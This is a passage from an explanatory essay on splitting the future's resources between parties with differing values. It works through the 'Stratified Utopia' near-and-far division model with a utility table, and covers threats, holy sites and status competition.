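the same result as in Cederborg's lottery. Forethought's essay recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even at some cost. A law against them would be the obvious answer, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept such a law or that it would last. People who made their living from threats would have a reason to oppose it, and decent people, who are less likely to make threats themselves, could lose most of what they own to those who do.

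Giving the majority control is also risky, because the majority could ban something it valued little but a minority valued highly, as some voters might ban a novel they never meant to read.

### Near and far

*Stratified Utopia*, another LessWrong essay, proposes dividing the universe by distance. A modest amount of space near Earth can satisfy "mundane" values, such as going to parties or raising children. "Exotic" values, such as creating as much well-being as possible, always benefit from more resources, and distant galaxies suit them as well as anywhere else.

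The essay gives a simple model. One party has mundane values and the other has exotic ones. Let x be the share of nearby resources that goes to the second party, and y the share of distant resources that does. Their satisfaction is

U₁ = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y)

U₂ = x + 100y.

If they split both the nearby and the distant parts of the universe equally, each gets 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If the first party takes everything nearby and the second takes everything distant, each gets 100. Owning the whole universe would give either of them only 101. They don't need to agree about what makes a future good, and separation works almost as well for them as it did in the pizza example.

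But this version of the model assumes that neither party minds what the other does. Suppose that the first party is Ruth and the second is Omar, and that he plans to fill the distant galaxies with simulated minds that she believes will suffer. If he had all the distant resources, she would lose c points, so her satisfaction is now

U₁ = 100(1 − x) + (1 − y) − cy.

Ruth gets 50.5 − c/2 from the equal split and 100 − c from full separation. Full separation leaves her worse off when

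100 − c < 50.5 − c/2, or c > 99.

The table compares three arrangements when c is 0 and when it is 199. In the second arrangement, Omar gives up his half of the nearby resources in return for another tenth of the distant ones.

| | Ruth, c = 0 | Ruth, c = 199 | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50.5 | −49 | 50.5 |
| Smaller trade (x = 0, y = 0.6) | 100.4 | −19 | 60 |
| Full separation | 100 | −99 | 100 |

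When c is 199, Ruth is 50 points worse off with full separation than with an equal split. But the smaller trade still helps both of them. It gives her the rest of her own neighbourhood, which she values highly, while Omar's empire grows only a little.

Some trade of this kind is possible at much higher values of c. If Omar gives up a nearby share a and receives a distant share b, Ruth gains 100a − (1 + c)b and Omar gains 100b − a. Some b makes both amounts positive as long as c is below 9,999. Above that, they could both gain only from the opposite trade, in which Ruth gives up part of her home to keep Omar out of some of the distant galaxies. Omar might then be tempted to make his plans sound worse than they are, so that she would give up more to limit them.

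### What separation can satisfy

Separation works for people who want a good life among friends. It also works for Lena, who refuses to eat pork, since she can keep her religion's rules wherever she lives. It can satisfy some world-directed values too. If Ruth wants the Amazon to survive and Omar wants to build vast cities, he can build them on other planets, provided she doesn't mind what happens there.

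Dividing the future doesn't help people who need the same place. *Stratified Utopia* notes that no simulation or distant copy could replace a holy site, so rival claims to one would remain no matter how many galaxies there were to share.

Competition for status is another difficulty. If Ines and Tomas each want to own more galaxies than the other, doubling the number can't satisfy both. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that people might compete for scarce, expensive land near Earth instead, which would leave most of space free, or agree to stop a contest that wastes resources without changing who is ahead. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less sure that people would run out of self-interested uses for space. Some might want galaxies as collector's items or for shrines to themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what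 their wealth might earn, so being rich hasn't led them to spend most of their income on other people.

Values about how everyone lives are the hardest to accommodate by dividing the future. A fanatic who wants every heretic punished would not be satisfied with a private galaxy. Neither would Ruth if she wants nobody to suffer anywhere, even though her wish is far better than the fanatic's.

*Stratified Utopia* puts the chance of a future like the one it describes at only about 5%. It also raises the concern that extrapolation could change mundane values into exotic ones. Ines may be content with her own neighbourhood because she has never thought about minds in other galaxies, or doesn't believe that simulated ones can suffer. If she learned enough to care about them, her c would rise from zero, and she would want a say in what happened there.
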